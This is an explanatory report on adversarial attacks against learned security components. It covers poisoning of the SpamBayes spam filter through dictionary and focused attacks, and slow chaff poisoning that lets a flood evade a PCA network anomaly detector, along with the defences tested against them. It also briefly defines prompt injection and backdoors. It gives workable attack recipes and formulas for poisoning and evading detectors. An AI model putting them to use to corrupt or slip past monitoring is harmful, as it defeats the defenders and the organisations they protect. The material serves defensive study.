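# Security architecture for enterprise systems with learned components: how adaptive defences respond to attacks on their own models

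## How learned components work in enterprise security and how they are attacked

Companies protect their computers, accounts and data with software that detects malicious mail, files and network traffic. Experts once wrote nearly all the rules for that software by hand, but much of it now contains learned components, parts whose behaviour comes from training data. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) recounts that researchers brought machine learning into intrusion detection because hand-written rules often miss intrusions that nobody has seen before. But attackers can mislead a trained model or corrupt what it learns.

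*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, defines the terms used for attacks on learned components. Four of these terms matter most here. Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model produces a wrong output. Poisoning means corrupting a model's training data so that the model later produces wrong outputs. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Prompt injection means placing text in material a language model processes so that the model treats the text as an instruction.

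### Where the models sit

Several models may process a message, connection or file before anyone looks at it. The mail filter scores each incoming message and delivers, quarantines or discards it, normally without human review. The network monitor, or intrusion detection system, watches traffic and raises alerts. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) distinguishes anomaly detection, which treats whatever is unusual for a user or machine as suspect, from policy detection, in which someone decides beforehand what behaviour is undesirable. On each endpoint (a laptop, server or other machine that runs security software), a scanner assesses files and programs.

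Alerts from all of these go to the security operations centre, or SOC, the team and tools that watch the organisation's systems and respond. The SOC's learned components group related alerts and rank them. A newer kind of SOC assistant is a language model that takes in alerts, logs and suspicious files and drafts a summary or proposes a response.

System designers choose how much each of these models decides alone. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*, David Martinez of MIT Lincoln Laboratory suggested basing this choice on confidence in the machine's decision and the consequences of acting on it. By these criteria, a machine can filter spam on its own because confidence is high and the consequences are low, but a human should decide when confidence is low and the consequences are high.

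Most mail filters, network monitors and endpoint scanners work as classifiers. Software extracts features from an item, such as the words in a message or the structure of a file. The model turns the features into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Training picks the model that makes the fewest or cheapest errors on labelled examples. In the notation of Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, the chosen classifier is

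f* = argmin over f of [ Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f) ]

where x is an item, y its true label (1 for malicious, 0 for benign), ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer, ρ a measure of how complicated the classifier is, and λ the weight on keeping it simple. The sum runs over the training set, yet the company cares about items that have not arrived yet. What connects them is an assumption that statisticians call stationarity: future data come from the same distribution as past data. An attacker who controls some of the training items, or some of the later ones, can break it.

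### The update loop

Even when nobody attacks the model, the assumption gradually fails because new software changes what normal traffic looks like and malware authors change their tools. This concept drift makes a fixed model less accurate, so security teams and vendors run an update loop. They collect and label data, then retrain, test and deploy the model, and outsiders have some influence at every step.

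Data collection is the stage most exposed to attackers. Anyone can email a company, and anyone who can reach its network can send packets through its monitor. Attackers can also influence which malware samples are collected, because vendors want new ones. Web repositories and honeypots (decoy machines that attract attacks) are used to gather training files. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that an attacker with no access to the training database can still supply new data through these sources.

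Labels are harder for an attacker to control than the training items themselves. Analysts may label items by hand or by watching what they do on a test system, and malware labels may come from antivirus signatures. NIST uses the term clean-label poisoning for attacks in which the adversary chooses the training items but does not control their labels. An attacker who knows how the labelling works can still choose items based on the labels they are likely to receive.

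How much an attacker can do during retraining depends on the share of the data they supplied. Barreno and colleagues concede that a learner could hardly learn anything useful if an attacker had arbitrary control over all of its data, so the practical question is how small a share is enough for an attack to succeed. Outsiders can also reach a model through suppliers, because a company that starts from someone else's pre-trained model or trains with third-party code libraries depends on the people who made them. Vassilev and colleagues call it model poisoning when an attacker alters the model's parameters directly.

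Standard accuracy tests usually detect poisoning that damages the whole model, but they can miss poisoning aimed at a few items because it can leave average accuracy almost unchanged. If the test items come from the same stream as the training items, the attacker may have supplied some of the test items too.

After deployment, outsiders can observe the model's behaviour. In the simplest method, which Wenke Lee of the Georgia Institute of Technology described at the National Academies workshop, an attacker sends test packets, notes which ones get through, works out what accepted traffic looks like, and adds noise to an attack until it resembles that traffic. The traffic and verdicts from deployment may then be included in the next round of data collection, so continuous learning gives an adversary repeated chances to shape the model. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that gradual attacks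 of this kind may be difficult to detect. Vassilev and colleagues list real campaigns against Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service in which attackers crafted samples after the model's release, relying on the next update to train on them.

### A defence that needs defending

A learned component is part of a company's defences and also needs defending itself. The 2006 paper separates these roles by using "intrusion" for an action against a computer system and "attack" for one against the learner that protects it. Such an attack is usually a means to an intrusion. Winder, Jubinski and colleagues (2021) explain in *Odyssey*, a report from the US research organisation MITRE, that an adversary who fools a model protecting an asset may bypass the protection, gain privileges or run unauthorised commands. The damage from a wrong verdict therefore depends heavily on what an adversary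 can reach by fooling the model, which a company can change without changing the model.

The word "adaptive" means different things when applied to defences and attacks. An adaptive defence is a security tool that changes its model, thresholds or responses according to what it observes. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence it faces. Either can occur without the other. A spam filter that retrains nightly is an adaptive defence, but it can face an ordinary attack, such as a spammer sending everyone the same message. A malware author who tweaks a file until a scanner passes it is making an adaptive attack, even if the scanner is a static defence that nobody has updated for a year.

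Test results for a defence mean little unless the reader knows what kind of attack was used. Defences have repeatedly withstood weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. Vassilev and colleagues cite Tramèr and colleagues, who circumvented 13 published defences with attacks adapted to them, and Carlini and Wagner, who bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs. A detection rate measured on last year's malware mostly reflects performance against attackers who were not trying to evade that particular detector.

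### The taxonomy of attacks

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks on learners along three axes, which they introduced in 2006 and refined in 2010. Influence separates causative attacks, which alter training through control over training data, from exploratory attacks, which exploit the model without altering its training. Security violation separates integrity attacks, which get malicious items past the defence, from availability attacks, which make the system unusable or block legitimate activity. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks on one item or service to indiscriminate attacks, where any success meets the attacker's goal. The axes are independent, so they give eight classes of attack, though the 2010 paper treats each axis as a spectrum.

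The taxonomy treats an attack as a game between attacker and defender. The influence axis sets the order of moves, with the adversary acting before the defender trains in a causative attack and afterwards in an exploratory one. The other two axes describe which errors cause harm and how widely the harm spreads. An availability attacker may not want to break in anywhere. In one example from the 2010 paper, an unscrupulous merchant wants a filter to block a competitor's sales traffic as intrusions.

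The table sets these classes beside the nearest NIST terms, with a network monitor as the example. The matching is approximate.

| Class in Barreno and colleagues | Against a network monitor | Nearest NIST term |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity, targeted | Planted traffic teaches the monitor to pass one chosen exploit | Targeted poisoning |
| Causative, integrity, indiscriminate | Planted traffic opens a gap for any of several exploits | Backdoor poisoning, or poisoning of a whole subpopulation |
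| Causative, availability, targeted | The monitor learns to block one legitimate service | Targeted poisoning |
| Causative, availability, indiscriminate | Errors multiply until administrators switch the monitor off | Availability poisoning |
| Exploratory, integrity (either kind) | The intruder reshapes an exploit until it passes | Evasion |
| Exploratory, availability (either kind) | Crafted traffic sets off false alarms or ties up the monitor | Energy-latency attack, where the aim is to exhaust computing resources |

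Definitions of an attack on "availability" differ. In 2006 the term meant causing so many false positives and false negatives that the system became useless. By 2010 it meant denial of service, usually by blocking harmless items. NIST uses it for disrupting access to the system's service, and classes forcing predictions that suit the attacker as an integrity violation. Training a filter to reject one competitor's mail would therefore probably violate integrity under NIST's definitions, but Barreno and colleagues class it as an attack on availability. Winder and colleagues use the term only for making models run too slowly or stop running.

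NIST also has categories that the older scheme lacks or mentions only in passing. Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model, often as preparation for evasion. Backdoors span both halves of the influence axis, since the attacker must plant the trigger during training and present it again later. Prompt injection fits the older scheme least well. It resembles an exploratory attack because it needs no influence over training, but it can do more than shift a score, since the model may follow the injected text over the instructions that the application's designer wrote. This happens because a language model receives instructions and data in one channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind decades of SQL injection, in which database software executes text that a user typed into a form. In direct injection the attacker is the user, while in indirect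 injection the attacker writes into a document, web page or other resource that the model will later take in. The indirect form matters most for an assistant that works with logs and suspicious files.

### What the attacker knows and can reach

NIST sorts attackers' knowledge into three levels. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. Few real intruders know this much, but assuming they do lets a defender test against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to submit items and see the verdicts. A gray-box attacker is somewhere in between and might, for instance, know which features a product extracts but not its parameters.

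An attacker's access is separate from their knowledge. They may control some of the training data, the inputs at the time of use, the model's parameters or its source code, or they may only be able to send queries. For language models, NIST adds control over external resources that the model reads. A claim that a defence works is incomplete unless it specifies the attacker's assumed knowledge and access.

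Secrecy gives learned components limited protection. Barreno and colleagues assume that attackers know the learning algorithm, as security engineers usually do, and doubt how much a company gains by hiding its training set. Knowing the algorithm might reduce the number of probes an attacker needs from one proportional to the size of the input space to only a few well-chosen ones. If many customers run the same model, an attacker with access to a copy can test inputs privately until one passes. An attacker without a copy can train a substitute model and attack that, because adversarial inputs often work on more than one model. Researchers used such a substitute to evade Proofpoint's mail protection.

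NIST reports that recent black-box evasion techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That figure may not hold for security products. A modified image only has to look right, but modified malware must still run and modified traffic must still obey the network's protocols. Methods from image research often produce examples that break those constraints.

In practice, attackers can use much cruder methods. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose case study Vassilev and colleagues summarise, examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. The sample excludes any page that fooled the detector with full confidence, but it suggests that simple manipulations are worth defending against first.

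### Error rates and the base rate

A false positive is a harmless item that the system flags as malicious, and a false negative is a malicious item that it passes as harmless. Vendors tend to quote rates for both, but an analyst needs to know the share of alerts that are real, which depends on how rare malicious events are.

Take a company with 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector that catches 99% of malicious events with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It raises 99 true alerts. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless events, which makes about 1,000 false alerts. By Bayes' theorem,

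P(malicious | alert) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

so about 9% of alerts are real. Neglecting the rarity of the thing one is looking for is the base-rate fallacy, and Axelsson applied it to intrusion detection in 1999. He supposed a small site with a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He doubted that such a rate was attainable. The inputs were assumptions, and he said so, but the structure of the result survives quite large changes in them.

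The next table varies the example above. In its last two rows, the company adds a second detector that has the same error rates as the first but makes mistakes independently of it.

| Change | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| False positives fall to 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| False positives fall to 0.001% | 99 | 10 | 91% |
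| Second detector, either one can raise an alert | 100 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Second detector, both must agree | 98 | 1 | 99% |

Reducing false positives raises the share of alerts that are real far more than improving detection does. This constrains every defence that adds alarms, including detectors for attacks on the models themselves. Such attacks are rarer than malicious events in general. If one event in a million each day is an input crafted to fool the model, a dedicated detector that always catches it and has a 0.1% false positive rate will produce about a thousand alerts, of which one is real.

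The benefit of requiring agreement in the last row depends on the models making independent errors. Models that learn the same task tend to draw overlapping decision boundaries, which is partly why an input that evades one can also evade another. An attacker who knows that both must agree also has to fool only one. Base rates differ by product too. If 30% of a million messages were spam, the same error rates would lead the system to flag 297,000 messages correctly and 700 wrongly, and the concern would shift to what those 700 messages contained.

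Acting on every one of these alerts is expensive, but ignoring them makes the detector pointless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses this dilemma with rules for waiting before responding. Axelsson expected security officers simply to learn to ignore the alarms. In his scenario, nobody would bother to look by the time there were 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of alarms were real. An availability attacker can aim for that point. In the example above, raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5% is enough to reach it, even though the detector would still catch 99% of malicious events.

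## A spam filter that learns from the mail it receives

Attackers can easily raise the false positive rate of a spam filter that learns from the mail it receives, because anyone can send it mail. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes relies entirely on learning. BogoFilter and the learning part of SpamAssassin use essentially the same algorithm, but SpamAssassin also applies hand-written rules, so corrupting its learner may do less harm.

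In the scenario studied, an organisation runs one filter for all its staff and retrains it periodically, perhaps weekly, on everyone's mail. The attacker can write any message body but has little control over the headers. The organisation always labels the attacker's messages as spam. Careful labelling does not prevent the attack, because these labels are already correct.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

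SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which include words, parts of web addresses and pieces of the header. It records whether a token occurs and ignores how often or in what order. The raw score of a token w is its spam rate divided by the sum of its spam rate and its legitimate rate. In the paper's notation,

P(w) = N_H N_S(w) / [ N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w) ]

where N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain w. A token that has appeared only in legitimate mail scores 0, and one that has appeared only in spam scores 1.

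A token that has appeared once or twice is weak evidence, so SpamBayes pulls its score towards a neutral value x:

f(w) = [ s / (s + N(w)) ] x + [ N(w) / (s + N(w)) ] P(w)

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w, and s controls how strongly the score is pulled toward x. By default x is 0.5 and s is 1, so a token seen in one training message gets a score halfway between its raw score and 0.5.

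To score a new message E, the filter takes at most 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with Fisher's method, a statistical test for pooling independent pieces of evidence:

I(E) = [ 1 + H(E) − S(E) ] / 2

H(E) = 1 − χ²₂ₙ( −2 Σ log f(w) )

The function χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, where n is the number of tokens used. S(E) has the same form as H(E), with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). High token scores move H towards 1 and S towards 0, so I(E) ranges from 0 for clearly legitimate mail to 1 for clear spam. By default, the filter labels a message legitimate if I(E) is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure in between.

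Some mail programs put messages marked unsure in a separate folder and others leave them in the inbox. Either way, somebody has to sort them by hand, so Nelson and colleagues consider marking a legitimate message unsure nearly as bad as a false positive.

### What a hundred messages do to one word

Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a supplier's name appears in 5 of the legitimate messages and in no spam. Its raw score is 0. An attacker then sends 100 messages containing the name, and the organisation labels them as spam and retrains. The spam rate rises to 100/5,100, or 0.0196, while the legitimate rate stays at 5/5,000, or 0.001. The new raw score is

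0.0196 / (0.0196 + 0.001) ≈ 0.95

Smoothing barely softens this, because 105 training messages now contain the name. The smoothed score goes from 0.08 to 0.95.

Common words are much harder to shift. The table compares the supplier's name with a word that starts out in 1,000 legitimate and 200 spam messages.

| Attack messages learned as spam | Raw score of the rare name | Raw score of the common word |
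|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.39 |

The effect on a whole message depends on how many of its words appeared in the attack messages. If the filter scores a legitimate message on 20 words, all as rare as the supplier's name, the message's score before the attack is practically 0. If the 100 attack messages contained 10 of those words, the score rises to about 0.55 and the filter marks the message unsure. If they contained 15, the score rises to about 0.98 and the message goes to the spam folder.

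### The dictionary attack

Adding a word to an attack message does not change the scores of the other words in it, and raising a word's score generally raises the score of any message that contains it. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail therefore does best by including every possible token. Such a message would be impossibly large, so the researchers simulated it and also built realistic versions from word lists. One list was the Aspell spell checker's dictionary, and others held the most frequent words in posts on Usenet, a network of discussion groups.

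They took their mail from a public research corpus of 92,189 messages, based on the energy company Enron's mail with spam added. Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), reran the attacks and reported the error rates for each word list. These are the results after the attacker added 101 messages, 1% of the training mail, to a training set of 10,000 that was half spam.

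| Word list | Words in each attack message | Legitimate mail misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Every token (simulated) | All | 96% |
| Usenet, large | 90,000 | 37% |
| Usenet, small | 25,000 | 19% |
| Aspell dictionary | 98,568 | 18% |

The small Usenet list had about a quarter as many words as the Aspell dictionary but did as much damage, because it contained the slang and misspellings people use in real mail. An attacker who knows how the victim writes can therefore use much less text.

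The 1% figure makes the attack look smaller than it was, because it is a share of messages and the attack messages were very long. When the attacker controlled 2% of the messages, the Aspell version contained seven times as many tokens as all the original training mail, and even the small Usenet version contained 1.8 times as many.

### The focused attack

A focused attack tries to make the filter block a particular message that the attacker expects the victim to receive. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants a competitor's bid blocked. The contractor sends the victim spam containing the names of competing companies, their products and their employees. The words are easier to guess if bids follow a common template. The attack messages can be of ordinary length, and adding unrelated words can disguise their purpose without weakening the attack.

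In the 2008 experiments, the attacker added 300 messages to an inbox of 5,000, or about 6% (the paper prints 16%). An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target changed the verdict on 60% of the 20 targets. When the attacker added 100 messages and guessed half the words, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. Nelson later repeated the test on targets with more than 100 tokens, and held constant the share of words the attacker knew instead of leaving it to chance. When the attacker knew half the words and controlled 1% of a 10,000-message training set, the filter misclassified over 90% of targets.

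The attacker's share of the training mail is a poor measure of how dangerous a focused attack is. Suppose the supplier's name from the earlier example still appears in only 5 legitimate messages, but the training set has grown to 10 million messages, half of them spam. One hundred attack messages are now only 0.001% of the total, but they still raise the name's raw score to 0.95, because its rates in spam and in legitimate mail have fallen by the same factor. A dictionary attack needs more messages as the training set grows, because the words it targets appear in more legitimate mail, but a bidder's name or a project title may stay rare at any scale.

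### Why the filter blocks good mail instead of passing spam

Both attacks are causative availability attacks in the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues. The filter trains on every attack message as spam, so it raises the spam scores of the words in that message. It also slightly lowers the scores of other words, because the total number of spam messages has grown.

If a company tracks only how much spam its filter catches, the filter may even seem to improve after a dictionary attack. In one of Nelson's tests, a clean filter trained on about 1,000 messages labelled 80% of spam as spam and most of the rest as unsure. When attack emails made up 1% of the training mail, the filter labelled between 98% and 100% of spam as spam. But the share of legitimate mail that it recognised fell from 97% to 66% with the Aspell list and to 47% with a Usenet list.

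When a spam filter blocks legitimate mail, spammers benefit only from how users react. Users who keep losing real mail may turn the filter off, or search the spam folder for missing messages and see the advertisements there. An attacker who wants to hide a competitor's bid needs neither reaction and would prefer that nobody notice the bid is missing.

To get spam delivered directly, an attacker needs the organisation's filter to learn some attack messages as legitimate. Nelson tested this with what he calls pseudospam, which has the body of an ordinary message and the headers of the spam the attacker plans to send later. Some users might not bother to mark such a message as spam, and the filter would then learn that its headers indicate legitimate mail. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified more than 80% of the attacker's later spam, up from about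 10%. It still caught other people's spam, which had different headers. Nelson considers this attack less plausible than the other two because it depends on users mislabelling mail. At a public mail service, however, spammers can open accounts and apply the wrong labels themselves.

### Rejecting messages that make the filter worse

The main defence that Nelson and colleagues proposed, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests how each new message would affect the filter before adding it to the training set. They drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from the existing mail. They trained one filter on the 20 and another on the same 20 plus the new message, then compared the two filters' errors on the 50. They ran five such trials with different samples and rejected the message if it made the results much worse on average.

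The first test used 120 ordinary spam messages and 105 dictionary attack messages. Each attack message reduced the number of correctly recognised legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between those values caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam.

In Nelson's larger test, RONI again caught every dictionary message, but it also wrongly rejected 2.8% of ordinary legitimate messages and 3.1% of ordinary spam. The filter trained on the remaining mail recognised 95% of legitimate messages, down from 97%, but caught 87% of spam, up from 80%. Nelson suggests that training on some ordinary messages does the filter more harm than good. He also warns that RONI could slow learning, since it may reject the first examples of a new kind of spam as harmful when the filter has not been trained on anything similar.

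RONI is slow because every candidate message requires several rounds of training and testing. In the Berkeley group's unoptimised experiments, it increased training time by two orders of magnitude. SpamBayes can avoid much of that increase because it learns a message just by updating some counts, but it still has to score the test messages. With three sets of 100 test messages per candidate, a company that trained on 100,000 messages a day would have to score 30 million test messages twice each day.

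RONI misses most focused attack messages. It tests how a message affects the filter's accuracy on a random sample of past mail, and a message that targets one future bid has little effect there. RONI removed 7% of attack messages when the attacker knew 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. The table gives the results of 35 focused attacks, each with attack messages making up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000 messages.

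| Share of the target's words known | Targets misclassified without RONI | Targets misclassified with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 21% |
| 30% | 70% | 64% |
| 50% | 94% | 81% |
| 90% | 100% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% | 79% |

Even RONI's perfect score against dictionary attacks may not hold outside the test conditions. In the 2010 tests, every attack message contained the whole word list, which made each message's effect easy to detect. An attacker who knew about RONI could split the list across many messages so that each did less damage. RONI also draws its samples from existing mail, which must be mostly clean. Gradual poisoning, the subject of the next case, can contaminate that mail.

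### Moving the thresholds

The other 2008 defence leaves the attack messages in the training set and adjusts the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. If all scores rise together, spam still ranks above legitimate mail, and new thresholds could separate them again.

To find those thresholds, Nelson and colleagues trained a filter on half of the training mail and used it to score the other half. For each possible threshold t they calculated

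g(t) = N_S,<(t) / [ N_S,<(t) + N_H,>(t) ]

where N_S,<(t) is the number of spam messages scoring below t and N_H,>(t) is the number of legitimate messages scoring above it. In other words, g(t) is the proportion of the errors at that threshold that are missed spam. They set the lower threshold where g was 0.05 and the upper one where it was 0.95, and also tried 0.10 and 0.90. This takes one training run on half the mail and one scoring pass over the rest, far less work than RONI.

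The adjusted filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam under dictionary attacks of any size tested, and it marked only a moderate amount of that mail unsure. But it also marked almost all spam unsure, even when the attacker controlled just 1% of the training mail, so users would have had to sort nearly all the spam themselves. The attack had evidently mixed up the ranking of messages as well as raising their scores.

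The paper reports threshold results only for dictionary attacks. A focused attack would probably defeat this defence too, because it raises the score of one future message without changing the scores of most of the mail used to set the thresholds.

### Size limits and later defences

A simpler idea is to keep huge messages out of the training set. When the 2008 paper appeared, Mason (2008) suggested limiting how many tokens the filter learns from each message, in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list. This would affect few legitimate messages, since fewer than 1% of those in the research corpus had more than 5,000 tokens, though the corpus's creators had removed many attachments.

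Nelson objects that an attacker can divide the dictionary among more messages. That is true, but the attacker must then send many more of them. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the 90,000-word list fills 18 messages. To put each word into 100 messages, the attacker must send 1,800, which raises the required share of a 10,000-message training set from 1% to about 15%. With the 25,000-word list, the attacker needs 500 messages, or just under 5%. A size limit is therefore an easy way to hinder dictionary attacks, though it doesn't hinder focused attacks, which already use short messages.

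*A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes* (2018) tests a defence that does not depend on attack messages being large. The attack messages were as long as real spam, with words drawn at random from either a vocabulary of 19,080 words or the 8,645 words more common in legitimate mail. The defence models the spam class as a mixture of groups, so that attack messages fall into a group of their own and leave the statistics for real spam almost unchanged. Its accuracy stayed around 90% at every attack strength, while a standard filter's fell rapidly under heavy attack. The defence works because the attack messages share a statistical pattern, which would be much weaker in a few focused messages built from business vocabulary.

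*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) still reports difficulty with focused attacks and again attributes it to the attacker's extra knowledge. It also describes a defence for linear classifiers that removes outliers from the training data, but this works poorly against less aggressive attacks, where the attacker's training items closely resemble real ones.

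### Poisoning attempts against filters in use

There was little sign in 2008 that spammers used dictionary attacks. Mason compared the method to one in a 2004 technical report from Dalhousie University and had not seen spammers try it in the four years since. Nelson, who was more suspicious, reproduces messages from 2006, 2007 and 2010 that consist of strings of unrelated words, several of them rare, and advertise nothing. They look like poisoning attempts, but he had not seen them in the volume needed to affect a large commercial filter such as Gmail's.

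Attackers have tried to poison Gmail's spam filter by corrupting its training labels. Google trains the filter partly on users' reports that a message was wrongly marked as spam. Bursztein (2018), who worked at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is Nelson's pseudospam attack without its weakest assumption, because the spammers supplied the false labels themselves. Bursztein does not give the number of reports, how much they changed the classifier or how much spam got through. His account is good evidence that attackers do this, but it does not show how well Google's defences worked.

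Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply, either by capping the number of examples per user or by giving less weight to each additional one. If a filter counts at most five reports per account, a spammer needs 200,000 accounts to get a million false reports counted. Spammers can buy accounts, so a cap makes an attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Bursztein observes that rate limits across the industry have helped create a busy black market in accounts.

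He advises running a new classifier on the same traffic as the old one and comparing their verdicts before the new one goes live. A sudden shift can reveal an attack even if nobody has identified the false reports. He also advises requiring the new version to correctly classify a curated "golden" set of attacks and normal content, an early form of the canary set that a later section examines. Such a set can catch broad damage with less computation than RONI, since it tests each new model once instead of testing every message. Like RONI, though, it can miss a focused attack on a message unlike anything in the set.

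Gmail also combines several detection systems, including a sender reputation system, a large linear classifier and a deep learning classifier, whereas SpamBayes relies only on word scores. Spammers who skew one of Gmail's systems still have to get past the others.

Attackers can also use false reports to block legitimate content, as the focused attack does. Bursztein calls this feedback weaponisation, and describes a black-market post on how to use Google against a competitor. In 2017, a group of users on the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's rating in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein advises defenders never to let user reports trigger a penalty directly, but to check whether the reports are authentic and combine them with other signals. He also warns against punishing whoever seems to benefit from fake activity, because Google had seen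 many cases in which attackers promoted innocent people's content, either to hide their own activity or to get those people penalised.

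## A network anomaly detector shifted by slow poisoning

Many network anomaly detectors learn what is normal from recent, unlabelled traffic, unlike spam filters, which learn from labelled mail. Anyone who can send traffic across the network can therefore influence what these detectors learn. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies this weakness in a detector for internet backbones, and Nelson's thesis gives the full results.

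The attacker in the study wants to flood a victim with traffic (a denial-of-service attack) and needs the flood to cross a provider's network undetected. An attacker who knows the date in advance, such as an election day, can spend weeks preparing the detector to miss the flood. This is a causative integrity attack, whereas the dictionary attack on SpamBayes targeted availability.

### How the detector models normal traffic

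A backbone network consists of nodes joined by links. A flow is all the traffic that enters at one node and leaves at another. The operator cannot observe flows directly inside the backbone, but routers report the total volume on each link, which is the sum of the flows that cross it.

Traffic volumes on different network links tend to rise and fall together. In 2004, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed describing this pattern with principal component analysis (PCA). The first principal component is the direction in which the link volumes vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. On Abilene, the backbone of the American Internet2 network, four components captured most of the variation in 54 link measurements.

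The detector subtracts whatever these four components can explain and examines the rest:

residual = (I − VVᵀ)(x − c)

Here x is the list of link volumes in a five-minute interval, c is their average in the training data, I is the identity matrix, and V is the matrix whose columns are the four components. The detector raises an alert if the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold. A sudden flood along one flow normally breaks the usual pattern across links, so it leaves a large residual.

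PCA selects components by variance alone, and an attacker can add variance. In a toy network of two links, each link's volume has a variance of 100, their covariance is 90, and the model uses one component. The component lies halfway between the two links, so a flood on the first link alone leaves 71% of its volume in the residual. If an attacker sends fluctuating traffic over the first link during training and adds 300 to its variance, the component turns towards that link, and the same flood leaves only 27% of its volume in the residual. The training residuals also spread out more, which raises the threshold. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the smallest flood that triggers an alert grows from about 13 units to about 97.

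### One week of added traffic

Nelson calls the added traffic chaff. His attacker controls a router or some client machines at one node and sends chaff along the flow that the later flood will use. The attacker cannot delay or remove other people's traffic or falsify the routers' reports. An attacker who knows nothing about current traffic adds a fixed amount at random times. One who can see the current volume on the entry link does better by adding chaff when that link is already busy:

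a(t) = ( max{0, x_s(t) − α} )^θ

where a(t) is the chaff added at time t, x_s(t) is the current volume on the entry link, α is usually the average volume, and θ controls the strength of the attack. This exaggerates the existing peaks and so increases the variance. The researchers also simulated an attacker who knows all traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. Such an attacker is unrealistic but indicates how far the method can go. Even with the freedom to use any link, the best strategy they derived was to put all the chaff on the links of the target flow.

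The data covered 24 weeks of Abilene traffic in 2004, with 12 nodes and 144 flows. For the main test, the researchers trained the detector on one week in August and tested it on the next. They simulated a flood on each flow in each of that week's 2,016 five-minute intervals, or about 290,000 floods. They chose these two weeks because the clean detector missed the fewest floods in them, so the baseline is favourable.

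Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. When chaff raised the average volume on the affected links by 10%, the attacker who could see only the entry link evaded detection 28% of the time, and the all-knowing attacker 38%. At 30% added traffic, the all-knowing attacker evaded detection about 90% of the time, but Nelson writes that operators would probably notice that much chaff. As the chaff increased, the detector raised fewer false alarms, but its detection rate also fell rapidly. With 20% added traffic, no choice of threshold made the detector much better than random guessing.

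Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) report in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* that giving the model more components does not protect against the attacks. More components let the model describe normal traffic in more detail, but they also give the attacker more directions in which the model accepts large changes.

### Increasing the chaff week by week

The operator retrains the detector every week because normal traffic changes. Before retraining, the system discards any interval that the current detector flagged, so a sudden large amount of chaff might never reach the training data. In a Boiling Frog attack, the attacker starts with a small amount that the detector doesn't flag, waits for the detector to train on it, and then sends slightly more. The cleaning step has the same weakness as RONI, because it depends on a model that the attacker has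 already shifted.

When the attacker added enough chaff to raise average traffic on the target links by 5% a week, the attack evaded detection 50% of the time after three weeks. At 15% a week, it evaded detection more than 70% of the time after three weeks. The cleaning step discarded only about 5% of the chaff on the slower schedules. On the 15% schedule, it discarded much more at first, but only about 5% after a month.

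The slow attack needs almost as large a total increase in traffic as a fast one. Three weekly increases of 5% compound to about 16%, while an attacker who poisons a single week needs an increase of roughly 18% to reach 50% evasion. Its advantage is that traffic changes little from one week to the next, so an operator who compares each week only with the one before may see nothing unusual.

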